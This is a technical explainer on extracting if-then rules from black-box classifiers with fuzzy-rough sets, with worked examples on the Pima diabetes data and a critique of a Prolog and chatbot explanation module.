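# Extracting if-then rules from black-box classifiers with fuzzy-rough sets, and checking the explanations across classifiers

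## Black-box classifiers, rules and fuzzy-rough sets

A classifier is a program that assigns cases to classes, such as a patient to "diabetic" or "not diabetic", or a loan application to "grant" or "refuse". Most classifiers learn to do this from past examples. Many of the accurate ones, such as neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees that vote), use so many calculations that nobody can follow how they assign a case to a class. Fuzzy-rough explanation describes such a classifier from outside, using a set of cases and the classes that the classifier gave them. It rewrites each case as an if-then rule in words, for instance "if glucose is high and age is medium, then diabetic", and scores each rule by how much the other rules conflict with it. Nápoles, Hoitsma and colleagues (2021), in *Prolog-based agnostic explanation module for structured pattern classification*,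 built an explainer of this kind in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The scores rest on fuzzy-rough set theory, which was developed around 1990 for other purposes.

### Explaining a classifier from outside

A classifier is a function b that takes a record x of m feature values and returns a class b(x). Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call it a black box when people cannot understand the reasoning behind the function and the output gives no clue to it. In practice, a black-box classifier is a trained model that people use only through its inputs and outputs, because its internals are too complicated or its owner keeps them secret.

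Accuracy alone is a poor reason to trust a black-box classifier. Guidotti and colleagues describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Testing it on similar photographs would not have exposed this, since the wolves in those would be standing in snow too. They also describe a program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London in the 1970s and 1980s. Its inputs did not include ethnicity, but it used surnames and places of birth, and it lowered the chances of women and ethnic minorities. In a study of 500,000 credit records, 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart at three large US credit agencies. Someone refused a mortgage because of one of those scores could reasonably ask what it depended on.

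Rules are an attractive form of explanation. The "if" part of a rule, its antecedent, lists conditions on the features, and the "then" part, its consequent, names a class. Guidotti and colleagues count rules, along with decision trees and linear models, among the few kinds of model that researchers generally accept as readable, and they point out that a person can study one rule without reading all the others. However, rules can conflict, since one case may satisfy the antecedents of two rules that name different classes. Many rule-based classifiers avoid this by ordering the rules and applying the first one that matches, but then each rule has to be read together with the ones above it. A fuzzy-rough explainer keeps the conflicting rules and measures the conflicts between them.

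Some explanation methods use the model's internal structure. Layer-wise relevance propagation traces a neural network's output back through its layers to the input features, and CHIRPS collects the decision paths followed by the trees in a random forest. Each works on only one classifier family. Model-agnostic methods need only the classifier's outputs, so they can explain both neural networks and random forests. The best known are LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one case, and SHAP, which uses a formula from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Both produce feature attributions, which are numbers for each feature's part in the decision. The fuzzy-rough module of Nápoles and colleagues is also model-agnostic, but it produces rules.

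If two classifiers give the same outputs on every recorded case, an explainer that receives only those records must produce the same explanation for both, however differently they work inside. It therefore matters whether the explainer may query the classifier with new cases or has only a fixed set of past decisions. Guidotti and colleagues raised this distinction in 2018 but set it aside because so little had been written on it. LIME queries the classifier with new cases, while the fuzzy-rough module builds its rules from a fixed set.

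Explanations can also be global, covering a classifier's whole logic, or local, giving the reasons for a single decision. Nápoles and colleagues class their module as local. This fits, since each rule is generated from one case, although the scores come from comparing each rule with all the others.

Three measures recur in this literature. Fidelity is the share of cases on which an explanation predicts the same class as the classifier it explains. Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule applies. Precision is the share of those cases that the classifier assigns to the rule's class. None of these measures uses the true class. An explanation should reproduce the classifier's mistakes, and correcting them lowers its fidelity.

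### Two patients who look alike

The Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak introduced rough sets in the early 1980s to deal with contradictory data. Fujita and Smarandache (2026), in *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models*, give an example table of six patients that is enough to build the whole theory.

| Patient | Fever | Cough | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | high | yes | flu |
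| p2 | high | yes | cold |
| p3 | high | no | flu |
| p4 | high | no | flu |
| p5 | normal | no | healthy |
| p6 | normal | no | healthy |

Patients p1 and p2 have the same fever and the same cough but different illnesses. Fever and cough alone can't distinguish the two patients, so no rule that uses only them can classify both correctly.

The set [x] contains all cases whose feature values match those of x. The patients fall into three such groups, {p1, p2}, {p3, p4} and {p5, p6}. The features cannot distinguish patients within a group, so the class of flu patients, A = {p1, p3, p4}, can only be approximated using whole groups. The *lower approximation* of A contains every x for which [x] lies entirely inside A, which gives {p3, p4}. The *upper approximation* contains every x for which [x] has at least one member in A, which gives {p1, p2, p3, p4}. The difference between them, {p1, p2},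 is the *boundary*. Patient p1 has flu but falls outside the lower approximation because p2 has the same feature values and does not have flu.

The lower approximation of "healthy" is {p5, p6}, and that of "cold" is empty, since the only patient with a cold has the same features as a patient with flu. Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, define the *positive region* of the table as the union of the lower approximations of all its classes, here {p3, p4, p5, p6}. Each of these patients has the same diagnosis as every other patient with the same features. (Nápoles and colleagues also use the term for a single class, where it means the lower approximation of that class.) The positive region contains four of the six patients, or 0.67, and Pawlak and Skowron read this fraction as the degree to which the diagnosis depends on the features. Recalculating it without a feature shows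 what that feature contributes. Without the cough column, p1 to p4 all have the same features, so only the two healthy patients stay in the positive region and the fraction drops to 0.33. Removing fever instead reduces it to zero.

The lower approximations directly give *certain* rules, such as "if fever is high and cough is no, then flu", and the upper approximations give *possible* ones, such as "if fever is high and cough is yes, then flu", which p2 contradicts. A rule is certain only in the sense that no case in the table has contradicted it so far. In *Rough Sets*, Pawlak, Grzymala-Busse and colleagues (1995) start from a different table of six patients, in which headache and temperature settle every diagnosis. One certain rule from this table is "if there is no headache and temperature is high, then no flu". They then add two patients. The first has no headache, a high temperature and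 flu, which eliminates this rule. The second has no headache, a very high temperature and no flu, so another rule, that a very high temperature means flu, now holds only for patients who also have a headache. The lower approximation of "no flu" now contains two of the eight patients, and the upper approximation contains six.

The positive region also depends on the columns. A blood test might separate p1 from p2 and bring both into the positive region. If we keep adding columns, or record temperature to three decimal places, eventually no two rows match. Every case is then in the positive region simply because no matching row can contradict it, which doesn't show that the columns help diagnose flu.

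### From "looks alike" to degrees of similarity

That last problem is acute for numerical data. Temperatures of 38.61 and 38.62 do not match, though no doctor would treat them as different. The classical remedy is to divide the scale into intervals, but this creates another problem. In *Fuzzy Rough Sets*, Cornelis, De Cock and Radzikowska give an example in which ages are divided at ten, so a child who has just turned eleven is treated as completely different from a ten-year-old and the same as a nineteen-year-old.

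Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets in 1965. A fuzzy set A assigns each case x a membership A(x) between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either contains x or does not. Cornelis's *Hybridization of Fuzzy Sets and Rough Sets* gives the example of the set of expensive hotels, where a higher nightly rate must never mean a lower membership. Otherwise, the memberships depend on the town and the guest's budget, so they are partly a matter of choice.

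Similarity can be graded in the same way, instead of two cases either matching or not. Let R(y, x) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which y is similar to x. Normally, every case must be fully similar to itself, R(x, x) = 1, and similarity must be symmetric, R(x, y) = R(y, x). Some definitions also require a graded form of transitivity, so that if x is close to y and y is close to z, then x cannot be too far from z. Unlike the groups in the flu table, the resulting neighbourhoods overlap. For example, if the similarity of two values on a scale is 1 minus the distance between them, with a minimum of 0, then 3.5 is similar to 3.1 to degree 0.6 and to 4.0 to degree 0.5, so it belongs partly to the neighbourhoods of both.

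The lower approximation can now take degrees too. Its classical condition was that [x] lies inside A, in other words that every case which looks like x belongs to A:

for all y: if y looks like x, then y is in A.

Each part of this sentence has a graded counterpart. "Y looks like x" becomes the number R(y, x), and "y is in A" becomes A(y). The "if ... then" becomes a function I, called an *implicator*, which takes the two numbers and returns the degree to which the implication holds. "For all" becomes the infimum, which in a finite table is just the smallest value. The infimum is the right counterpart because, among truth values that are only 0 or 1, the smallest is 1 exactly when all of them are. Put together, the membership of x in the lower approximation of A is

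(R↓A)(x) = inf over y of I(R(y, x), A(y)).

The upper approximation is derived in the same way from "there is a y that looks like x and is in A". The largest value represents "there is", and a t-norm, which is a graded "and", takes the place of the implicator.

The function I must be an implicator, which means that it must not increase when its first argument grows, must not decrease when its second grows, and must agree with ordinary logic when both arguments are 0 or 1. Therefore I(1, 0) = 0, because a true "if" part with a false "then" part breaks the implication, and the other three combinations give 1. Cornelis and colleagues also require that I(1, a) = a for every a, so that an implication with a fully true "if" part is exactly as true as its "then" part.

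Under these conditions, only cases that resemble x and lie at least partly outside the class can lower x's membership. Since I(0, 0) = 1 and I cannot decrease as its second argument grows, I(0, a) = 1 for every a, so a case with no similarity to x has no effect on x. Similarly, I(r, 1) = 1 for every r, so a case that belongs fully to the class has no effect either.

In a small example, a patient with flu has a temperature of 38.6, and similarity is 1 minus the difference in degrees, with a minimum of 0. A second flu patient has 38.5, a patient with a cold has 38.9, and a healthy one has 37.0. Only the patient with a cold limits the first patient's membership of the lower approximation of the flu class, because the second flu patient belongs to that class and the healthy patient has similarity 0. The patient with a cold has similarity 0.7, which the Łukasiewicz implicator, I(a, b) = min(1,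 1 − a + b), turns into a membership of 0.3. Adding more flu patients, even at 38.6, would not raise it. Verbiest, Cornelis and Jensen (2012), in *Fuzzy Rough Positive Region based Nearest Neighbour Classification*, derive the general pattern with another common implicator: when classes are all-or-nothing, membership of the lower approximation equals 1 minus the similarity of the most similar case outside the class.

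The Gödel implicator returns 1 when a ≤ b and b otherwise. It also meets every condition above, and on the same four patients it gives 0. Greco, Inuiguchi and Slowinski (2006), in *Fuzzy rough sets and multiple-premise gradual decision rules*, argued that the choice of implicator or t-norm is always arbitrary to some extent, because no rule picks out the right one. They also objected that such functions treat membership degrees as quantities, when people can usually only rank them. Their example uses a graded "or" that adds two degrees and stops at 1. With degrees 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, joining the largest to the smallest gives 0.6, and joining the middle two gives 0.5. If the largest becomes 0.4 and the smallest 0.05, the four degrees keep their ranking, but the results become 0.45 and 0.5, so their order reverses. The objection seems right to me as a warning about comparing scores across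 settings, though it does not show a flaw in the formula's logic.

The infimum has a weakness whichever implicator is used. If a single case is fully similar to x and lies fully outside the class, the membership of x is I(1, 0) = 0, however many other cases agree with x. Cornelis describes the extreme result, an empty lower approximation, and reviews the repairs. Wojciech Ziarko's version of rough sets admits x when at least a chosen fraction of the cases that look like it belong to the class, and later fuzzy versions replace the smallest value with a weighted average that gives more weight to small values. Nápoles and colleagues kept the plain infimum, so one odd decision by the classifier can sharply lower the score of every rule that resembles that case.

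### Earlier uses of the positive region

Proposals to combine fuzzy and rough sets date from the late 1980s. Cornelis and colleagues credit the earliest to Akira Nakamura and to Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, whose 1990 paper became the usual reference. In 2002 Anna Maria Radzikowska and Etienne Kerre gave the general definition above, which leaves the choice of implicator and t-norm open and covers several of the earlier proposals.

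Researchers had long used positive regions for feature selection and classification before they used them for explanation. To select features, they find a smallest set of columns that keeps the dependency fraction unchanged, as in the flu table, and discard the rest. Nearest-neighbour classification gives a new case the class of the most similar known cases. Verbiest and colleagues proved that an earlier fuzzy-rough version, which added up memberships of the lower and upper approximations, always copied the class of the single nearest neighbour. They proposed weighting each neighbour by its membership of the positive region instead, so that borderline and mislabelled cases would count for less. On 40 datasets, with six neighbours, average accuracy was 81.96%, against 81.93% for the same fuzzy method without the weights and 80.56% for plain nearest neighbours. Positive-region membership is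 a sensible measure of how contested a case is, but weighting by it barely improved accuracy in this test.

### Imprecision, contradiction and probability

Fuzzy sets and rough sets address different defects in a description. Pawlak and Skowron borrow a comparison from Dubois and Prade, in which fuzzy sets concern the shades of grey in a digital image and rough sets concern the size of its pixels. "High fever" is imprecise even when there is only one patient. The conflict between p1 and p2 arises only when two patients are compared, and it would remain even if everyone agreed on the exact temperature that counts as "high". Nápoles and colleagues follow this division, using fuzzy sets to turn numbers into words and rough sets to measure how consistent the resulting rules are.

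Neither number is a probability, and Nápoles and colleagues warn that swapping one theory for another often misleads. In the flu table, half of the patients who look like p1 have flu. Pawlak and Skowron call that share *rough membership*, and it does behave like a conditional probability. The membership of p1 in the lower approximation, however, is 0. If 99 out of 100 identical patients had flu, rough membership would be 0.99, but membership of the lower approximation would still be 0. Reading the latter as a probability can also overstate the evidence, because a patient who resembles nobody in the table has a membership of 1 without any comparable case to support it.

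In an explanation, the classes in the table are the classifier's outputs rather than diagnoses, so contradictions have different causes. A trained classifier normally returns the same class for the same input, so two cases with identical feature values cannot conflict as p1 and p2 do. Cases can conflict, however, when their numerical values are converted into words. If the classifier switches from "cold" to "flu" at 39 degrees, patients at 38.4 and 39.6 may both be labelled "high fever" but have different classes, because the vocabulary does not distinguish between them. Graded similarity can also create conflict, since two similar cases on either side of the switching point count against each other even though the classifier has classified both according to its own boundary.

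## From classified cases to a rule base that answers questions

Nápoles and colleagues published their fuzzy-rough module in the journal *Information Sciences* in 2023, after a preprint in December 2021 and a revision in November 2022. The module first fills gaps in the table of classified cases, rescales the numbers and replaces each number with a word. It then writes and scores rules, which a chatbot uses to answer questions.

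The worked example uses the Pima Indians diabetes data, a standard teaching dataset on 768 women of Pima heritage aged 21 or over. It has eight features: number of pregnancies, blood glucose, blood pressure, skin fold thickness, insulin, body mass index (BMI), a "pedigree" score for family history, and age. The class is the result of a diabetes test. Templ, who made a synthetic replacement, reports that the team that collected the data said it should not have been distributed and asked for redistribution to stop.

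### Gaps that look like zeros

The module first fills in missing values and normalises each numerical feature. Nápoles and colleagues give no formula for the normalisation, but their plots run from 0 to 1, which fits the usual rescaling (x − min) / (max − min). Glucose runs from 0 to 199 in KEEL's *Pima Indians Diabetes data set*, a copy whose feature and class names match those in the module's output. With this rescaling, a reading of 129 would become 0.65.

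KEEL also lists the data as having no missing values, but this is true only in the sense that no cell is empty. According to mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, a copy for the statistical language R, the file contains physically impossible values such as a blood pressure of 0. In a data profile by Epistasis Lab (2020), 374 of the 768 insulin values (48.7%) are zero, as are 227 skin fold values, 35 blood pressures and 11 BMIs. These zeros almost certainly stand for measurements that nobody took or recorded.

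This file records missing values as zeros, so a routine that looks for empty cells finds nothing to fill. Nápoles and colleagues do not mention recoding the zeros. If they left them in, nearly half of the women enter the next step with an insulin value of 0, which the module labels "very low". Someone reading a rule with that label would mistake a missing measurement for a very low one.

### Turning numbers into words

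The module replaces numbers with words by running fuzzy c-means clustering on each numerical feature separately. Fuzzy c-means gives every value a degree of membership in each of c groups, whereas ordinary clustering puts it in exactly one. The memberships of one value add up to 1. The user chooses c, which is five in the diabetes example.

Each group j has a centre z_j. The membership of value x_i in group j depends on how far x_i is from that centre compared with all the others:

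μ_ij = 1 / Σ_l ( |x_i − z_j| / |x_i − z_l| )^(2/(q − 1))

Each centre is a weighted average of all the values, with weights that depend on the memberships:

z_j = Σ_i (μ_ij)^q x_i / Σ_i (μ_ij)^q

The exponent q, which most authors write as m, must be greater than 1, and larger values make the groups fuzzier. The memberships and the centres depend on each other, so the algorithm starts from a guess and applies the two formulas in turn until the numbers stop changing.

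Suppose the five centres for glucose settle at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and take q = 2, so that the exponent in the first formula is also 2. The glucose reading of 0.65 lies 0.55, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.25 away from them. For the fourth centre, the sum in the denominator is

(0.05/0.55)² + (0.05/0.35)² + (0.05/0.15)² + (0.05/0.05)² + (0.05/0.25)² = 1.18,

so the membership is 1/1.18, or 0.85. The same calculation gives 0.09 for the third centre, 0.03 for the fifth, 0.02 for the second and 0.01 for the first.

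In the second formula, values far from a centre have little influence on it. If three readings of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7 have memberships 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 in a group, their weights are 0.01, 0.64 and 0.81, and the centre is 0.65, compared with a plain average of 0.5.

Nápoles and colleagues describe the clustering as two-dimensional, with each value x entered as the pair (x, x). The result is the same as clustering the single values, because every point and every centre lies on the diagonal. Each distance therefore grows by the same factor, √2, which cancels in the ratios of distances.

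The exponent matters more. Lowering q from 2 to 1.5 raises the membership in the example from 0.85 to 0.99. Nápoles and colleagues do not state their q, but all sixteen memberships in their two printed rules are at least 0.945. With q = 2 and evenly spaced centres like those above, a value would have to lie within about 0.03 of a centre to reach 0.945. Either these two women's values are very close to the centres on all eight features, or q was below 2. A low q pushes most memberships towards 1, which makes it hard to tell which values are borderline.

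The module then sorts the centres from lowest to highest and labels them very low, low, medium, high and very high. It gives each number the label with the largest membership, which is always the label of the nearest centre. In the example, 0.65 becomes "high", and the module stores that label with its membership of 0.85. Features that are already categories keep their original values, with a membership of 1.

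This automatic naming improved on a 2020 module from the same group, which required an expert to adjust the membership functions by hand. However, the words show only a rank within the dataset. If every woman in the file had healthy glucose, the top group would still be labelled "very high". Nápoles and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that an expert must choose words that suit the feature, since "low age" is an odd way to describe a young person.

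### One rule for each case

The module does not look for general patterns that cover many cases. It writes one rule for every case, and each rule has a condition on every feature. Case 504 in the diabetes example gives a rule with these eight conditions:

| Feature | Symbol | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancies | very high | 0.945 |
| Glucose | very high | 0.973 |
| Blood pressure | medium | 0.955 |
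| Skin fold thickness | high | 0.945 |
| Insulin | very low | 0.999 |
| BMI | medium | 0.956 |
| Pedigree | very low | 0.998 |
| Age | medium | 0.972 |

The consequent is a positive test, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.85. The rule as a whole has a confidence of 0.877. In Prolog, with the middle conditions left out, the rule has this form:

`input([504, [vh, 0.945], [vh, 0.973], ..., [m, 0.972], 0.877]) :- output([tested_positive, 0.85]).`

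The sign `:-` means "if", and Prolog puts the conclusion on the left, so the stored rule goes from the classifier's output to the patient's features. Nápoles and colleagues reversed it on purpose because they wanted to start from a desired outcome and ask which features go with it. The reversed rule makes no sense as a logical implication, since a positive test does not imply a very high number of pregnancies. It works because Prolog uses the rules as a lookup table to find the cases that match a given output.

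A rule with eight conditions also doesn't show which of them matter. One of the three highest-scoring rules in the example predicts a negative test for a patient with a medium number of pregnancies, low glucose, low blood pressure, high skin fold thickness, medium insulin, low BMI, a high pedigree score and low age. A doctor might guess that the low glucose was decisive and that the high pedigree score counted toward a positive test, but nothing in the rule supports that guess over any other.

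### What the classifier contributes

The clustering uses only the feature values, so the antecedents are complete before the classifier affects the rule base. The classifier supplies only the class in the consequent and its probability. The class also affects rule confidence, which measures conflict between rules with different consequents.

If a classifier ignored seven of the eight features and returned "positive" whenever normalised glucose exceeded 0.65, the module would still produce rules with eight conditions, and the rule for case 504 would still list skin fold thickness and pedigree. Replacing this classifier with a neural network that uses all eight features in complicated ways would leave every antecedent the same and could change only the consequents, probabilities and confidence scores.

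If two classifiers trained on the diabetes data disagree about 40 of the 768 women, the rules for the other 728 are worded identically, even if one model relies on glucose and the other on age.

Nápoles and colleagues say that the module can answer what-if questions without a classifier by using the true labels in place of predictions, in which case the rules describe only the dataset.

The diabetes example uses a random forest trained on 614 of the cases, with 154 kept for testing. If the rule base covers the whole dataset, 614 of its rules come from cases that the forest had already seen with their true labels. A random forest with fully grown trees reproduces nearly all of its training labels, so the consequents of most of those rules would repeat the recorded diagnosis. The test cases, on which the forest made many more mistakes, would be more informative about how it classifies new patients.

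### 768 rules and 390,625 possible antecedents

Five symbols on each of eight features allow 5⁸ = 390,625 different antecedents. The 768 women can account for at most 768 of them, or 0.2%, so most antecedents must match no case. Three symbols per feature still allow 6,561 combinations, and only with two per feature does the number, 256, fall below the number of cases. Real patients are also not spread evenly over the combinations, because features such as age and pregnancies rise together.

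This is not much of a problem for a question that mentions only a few features. Two features have 25 combinations of symbols, with an average of 31 women in each. The average falls to 6 with three features and to just over 1 with four. A user who describes a new patient using all eight features will usually find that no rule matches.

Graded memberships do not change this, because Prolog matches the words exactly. Nápoles and colleagues say that the reasoning is "crisp" even though the rules are fuzzy. In the glucose example, 0.59 is nearer to 0.5 and becomes "medium", while 0.61 is nearer to 0.7 and becomes "high". A search for high glucose therefore returns the woman with 0.61 and misses the one with 0.59, although their glucose values are almost the same. The memberships appear beside the answer as a guide to how far to trust it. A user can also set limits on them, such as accepting only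 rules with a confidence above 0.8.

### Asking questions

The program turns a question into a Prolog query in three steps. It deletes any outcome left over from earlier questions, adds the desired outcome as a fact, and looks for a stored case that matches the known features, leaving the unknown ones blank for Prolog to fill in. The probability in the added fact can also be left blank to match any value.

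Few doctors write Prolog, so Nápoles and colleagues added a chatbot, built with the open-source toolkit Rasa. It recognises the type of question and the names and values in it, runs the query, and inserts the result into a sentence template. It can also load the data, train the random forest, list the rules with the highest confidence, and report how much the fuzzy-rough regions change when a feature such as age is removed. Nápoles and colleagues treat this change as a proxy for bias.

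The forest in the example had an accuracy of 0.766 on the 154 test cases. If the rows of the printed results table are the true classes, as is usual, 99 of these women had tested negative and 55 positive. The forest classified 83 of the 99 correctly but missed 20 of the 55. Always answering "negative" would have given an accuracy of 0.643, so the rules explain a fairly weak classifier.

The what-if question in the example gives a very low number of pregnancies, low glucose and a negative test, and asks for the woman's age. The answer is "very low", with a membership of 0.991, from a rule with a confidence of 0.954. Here the user supplies the classifier's output and gets back an input, whereas "what if" normally means changing an input and seeing what the classifier does. The answer correctly describes one woman in the stored data, but several others might also match, perhaps with different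 ages, and Nápoles and colleagues do not describe how the chatbot chooses which one to report.

### The printed counterfactual

Nápoles and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation in the usual way, as small changes to a case that would lead the classifier to the desired outcome. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn that the bank's model would have approved the loan if their income had been 5,000 higher.

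In one example, the user asks what values pregnancies and glucose should take, with age at medium, for the test to be negative instead of positive. The chatbot replies that pregnancies should be very high (membership 0.929) and glucose high (membership 0.924). The rule has a confidence of 0.883.

The reply makes sense only as a search result. The query found a woman in the table of medium age, with high glucose and a very high number of pregnancies (the maximum in this dataset is 17), whom the forest classified as negative. The reply would be absurd as advice, because high glucose is a sign of diabetes and having more children does not lower a woman's risk.

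The query doesn't include the patient's current number of pregnancies or glucose level, so it can't be used to find a small change to them. For case 504 the reply happens to be reasonable, because her number of pregnancies is already very high and her glucose would only have to drop from very high to high. But a woman of the same age with few pregnancies and medium glucose, also classified as positive, would get the same reply and would have to raise both.

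Another problem is that the user did not mention the other five features, so the woman in the matching rule can have any blood pressure, skin fold thickness, insulin, BMI and pedigree score. She may have been classified as negative because her BMI was low, in which case changing the patient's glucose level to match hers would not change the patient's classification. These unmentioned differences can be large. In the two rules printed in the article, case 503, classified as negative, shares only medium blood pressure and very low insulin with case 504. Using it as a counterfactual for case 504 would mean changing six features, including age.

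The procedure also does not run the classifier on the changed case. To do so, it would take the patient's own values, replace pregnancies and glucose with numbers that correspond to the suggested words (such as the centres of the groups), and pass the result to the forest. This check would take little computation because the chatbot has just trained the forest. Without it, only the decision about the stored woman is known to be negative.

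Other methods build these requirements into the search. A well-known formulation by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell looks for an input close to the original for which the model itself gives the desired result. A method called FACE also looks for changes a person could reach along a plausible path. The fuzzy-rough module could move in this direction. It would take the patient's full record, find the most similar rule with the desired class, hold fixed whatever she cannot change, and test the altered record on the classifier.

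Nápoles and colleagues have a good argument for using stored cases. Every case in the rule base is real, whereas methods that invent cases may propose combinations of values that never occur. The forest classified this woman as negative, which shows that a very high number of pregnancies and high glucose at medium age are not enough for a positive result. The printed answer is therefore more useful as a counterexample to a simple theory of the classifier than as a suggestion of what a patient should change.

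### Fitting the symbols to the classifier

The clustering does not take the classifier into account, so one word can cover values on both sides of a decision boundary. For example, "high fever" covered temperatures both below and above 39 degrees for the classifier that switched from "cold" to "flu" at that point.

Tekin (2026), in *Fuzzy Rule-Based Explanations for Tabular Black-Box Classifiers*, fitted the symbols to the classifier's decisions instead. For each feature, his method trains a small decision tree to predict the classifier's output from that feature alone. To obtain K symbols, it limits the tree to K leaves, and so to at most K − 1 thresholds. These thresholds divide the feature's range into intervals, and each symbol is centred at the midpoint of its interval. Membership is 1 at the centre and falls linearly to 0 at the neighbouring centres.

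This brings the symbols closer to the classifier's boundaries but does not align them exactly. Suppose the tree finds thresholds at 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The midpoints of the three intervals, 0.3, 0.65 and 0.85, become the centres of "low", "medium" and "high". The best-fitting word changes halfway between neighbouring centres, at 0.475 and 0.75, so a value of 0.55 is "medium" even though it is below the 0.6 threshold. The word changes exactly at a threshold only when the intervals on either side are equally wide.

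On five datasets, Tekin compared ways of placing the centres, with a random forest as the classifier and three symbols per feature. He used his own rule-building method, whose rules can predict a class for a new case. Average fidelity was 0.893 with centres fitted to the classifier and 0.886 with centres from k-means, which is like fuzzy c-means but assigns each point to a single cluster. Placing the centres at equally spaced percentiles gave 0.868.

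The small advantage over k-means depends on one dataset. Fitting to the classifier raised fidelity from 0.896 to 0.936 on census income data, but lowered it from 0.856 to 0.829 on gamma-ray telescope data. On the other three datasets, fidelity differed by at most 0.01. Clustering the data with k-means instead seems to lose little fidelity on average, at least with this classifier and these datasets.

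Looking at one feature at a time also has a limit that better placement cannot remove. Tekin tested an artificial problem in which a case is positive when two features have the same sign. Neither feature alone predicts the class, so a one-feature tree cannot find a useful threshold. The random forest reached an accuracy of 0.987, but the fuzzy rules had a fidelity of only 0.736. An older method of building fuzzy rules, without the fitted symbols, had a slightly higher fidelity, 0.752.

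Fitted symbols also make classifiers harder to compare. If "high glucose" begins at 0.6 for a random forest and at 0.7 for logistic regression, the same wording describes different patients for each classifier, and differently worded rules may describe the same patients. Symbols from clustering are the same for every classifier, but so are the resulting antecedents, which are therefore certain to agree even before any classifier is trained.

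## Scoring a rule by its membership of the positive region

Besides the class and its probability, only rule confidence depends on the classifier. This confidence is low when similar rules lead to different classes. Users can filter answers by it, so they need to know what a score of 0.877 or 0.954 means.

### From class probabilities to a score

The calculation applies the formula for the lower approximation to rules instead of patients. Nápoles and colleagues begin by turning each class j into a fuzzy set of rules, A_j. The membership of rule x in this set is

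A_j(x) = P(j | x) if x concludes class j, and 0 if x concludes another class,

where P(j | x) is the probability that the classifier gave to class j. The rule for case 504, a positive test with a probability of 0.85, belongs to "positive" to degree 0.85. It belongs to "negative" to degree 0, although the forest presumably gave that class the remaining 0.15. If a classifier returns no probabilities, the module sets P(j | x) to 1. Every membership is then 0 or 1, and the classifier's outputs are called hard labels.

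The similarity between two rules depends on a distance d between their antecedents:

R(y, x) = A_j(x) · exp(−λ d(x, y)).

Here j is the class of x, and λ is a positive smoothing parameter that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With λ = 1, the exponential is 1, 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050 at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3. The factor A_j(x) reduces all the similarities of a rule if the classifier assigned its class with low confidence.

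The distance is a sum with one term for each feature. Nápoles and colleagues offer two versions of the term. In the *simple distance*, it is 0 if the two rules have the same symbol for that feature and 1 if they have different symbols. The *refined distance* also gives 1 for different symbols, but for the same symbol it gives

0.5 · (1 − min(μ(x), μ(y))),

where μ(x) and μ(y) are the memberships that the clustering attached to the symbol in each rule. This term is 0 when the word fits both numbers perfectly and approaches 0.5 as the worse fit gets worse.

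The final formula is

confidence(x) = min{ A_j(x), inf over y of I(R(y, x), A_j(y)) }.

The infimum is the lower approximation defined earlier, with I as the implicator. The outer minimum is an addition to that definition. *Fuzzy-Rough Cognitive Networks* (Nápoles, Mosquera and colleagues, 2018) had already used it in a classifier, taking it from a formulation by Inuiguchi and colleagues. Normally every case is fully similar to itself, so comparing x with itself gives I(1, A_j(x)) = A_j(x), and the infimum cannot exceed x's membership in its own class. In the module, a rule with a probability of 0.85 is similar to itself to a degree of at most 0.85. Since I(0.85, 0.85) = 1, comparing the rule with itself no longer limits the score. The outer minimum restores the limit, so no rule's confidence can exceed its class probability.

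### The distance to the nearest opposing rule

With hard labels and the Łukasiewicz implicator, I(a, b) = min(1, 1 − a + b), the formula becomes very simple. The rule x belongs fully to its class, so the outer minimum has no effect. As before, cases that belong fully to the class, here the rules that conclude it, have no effect. If a rule y concludes a different class, then A_j(y) = 0 and the implicator returns 1 − exp(−λ d(x, y)). This is smallest for the nearest opposing rule, the most similar rule that concludes a different class. If d* is the distance to that rule, then

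confidence(x) = 1 − exp(−λ d*).

It is the earlier result, 1 minus the similarity of the most similar case outside the class, with an exponential as the similarity. With λ = 1 and the simple distance, d* is the number of symbols by which the rule differs from its nearest opposing rule:

| Differing symbols | Confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.632 |
| 2 | 0.865 |
| 3 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.982 |

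With eight features, the score can take only nine values. A score of 0.865, for example, means that the most similar rule with another class differs in two symbols. Telling a doctor this would probably help more than giving the decimal, which could be mistaken for a probability.

The closed form does not include the true class. If a classifier predicted "negative" for every patient, there would be no opposing rules, and every rule would have a confidence of 1.

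Because d sums over the features instead of averaging them, scores also rise with the number of features, so a high average confidence on a dataset with many features may reflect only their number. For example, a rule that differs from its nearest opposing rule in a quarter of its symbols has a confidence of 0.865 with eight features (two differing symbols) and 0.999 with 28 features (seven differing symbols), as in a dataset on national flags that Nápoles and colleagues also used.

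Halving the smoothing parameter λ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the confidence at two differing symbols from 0.865 to 0.632. With hard labels, changing λ never changes which of two rules scores higher, because 1 − exp(−λ d*) always grows with d*, but it does change which rules pass a fixed cut-off. If a user accepts only rules with a confidence above 0.8, a rule must differ from every opposing rule in at least two symbols when λ = 1, and in at least four when λ = 0.5. Nápoles and colleagues recommend λ = 1 and warn that larger values can make confidence unrealistically high, because each rule is then barely similar to any other.

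### Six patients and a forest

Suppose a table has two features, glucose and BMI, each with the symbols low, medium and high. A random forest classifies two women with low glucose as negative and four others as positive. With hard labels, the simple distance and λ = 1, the scores are:

| Case | Glucose | BMI | Forest's class | Distance to nearest opposing rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
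| a | low | low | negative | 2 | 0.865 |
| b | low | medium | negative | 1 | 0.632 |
| c | medium | medium | positive | 1 | 0.632 |
| d | medium | high | positive | 2 | 0.865 |
| e | high | high | positive | 2 | 0.865 |
| f | high | medium | positive | 1 | 0.632 |

The mean confidence is 0.748. Cases b and c differ only in glucose, so each limits the other's score. Case a differs from every positive case in both features and gets a higher score.

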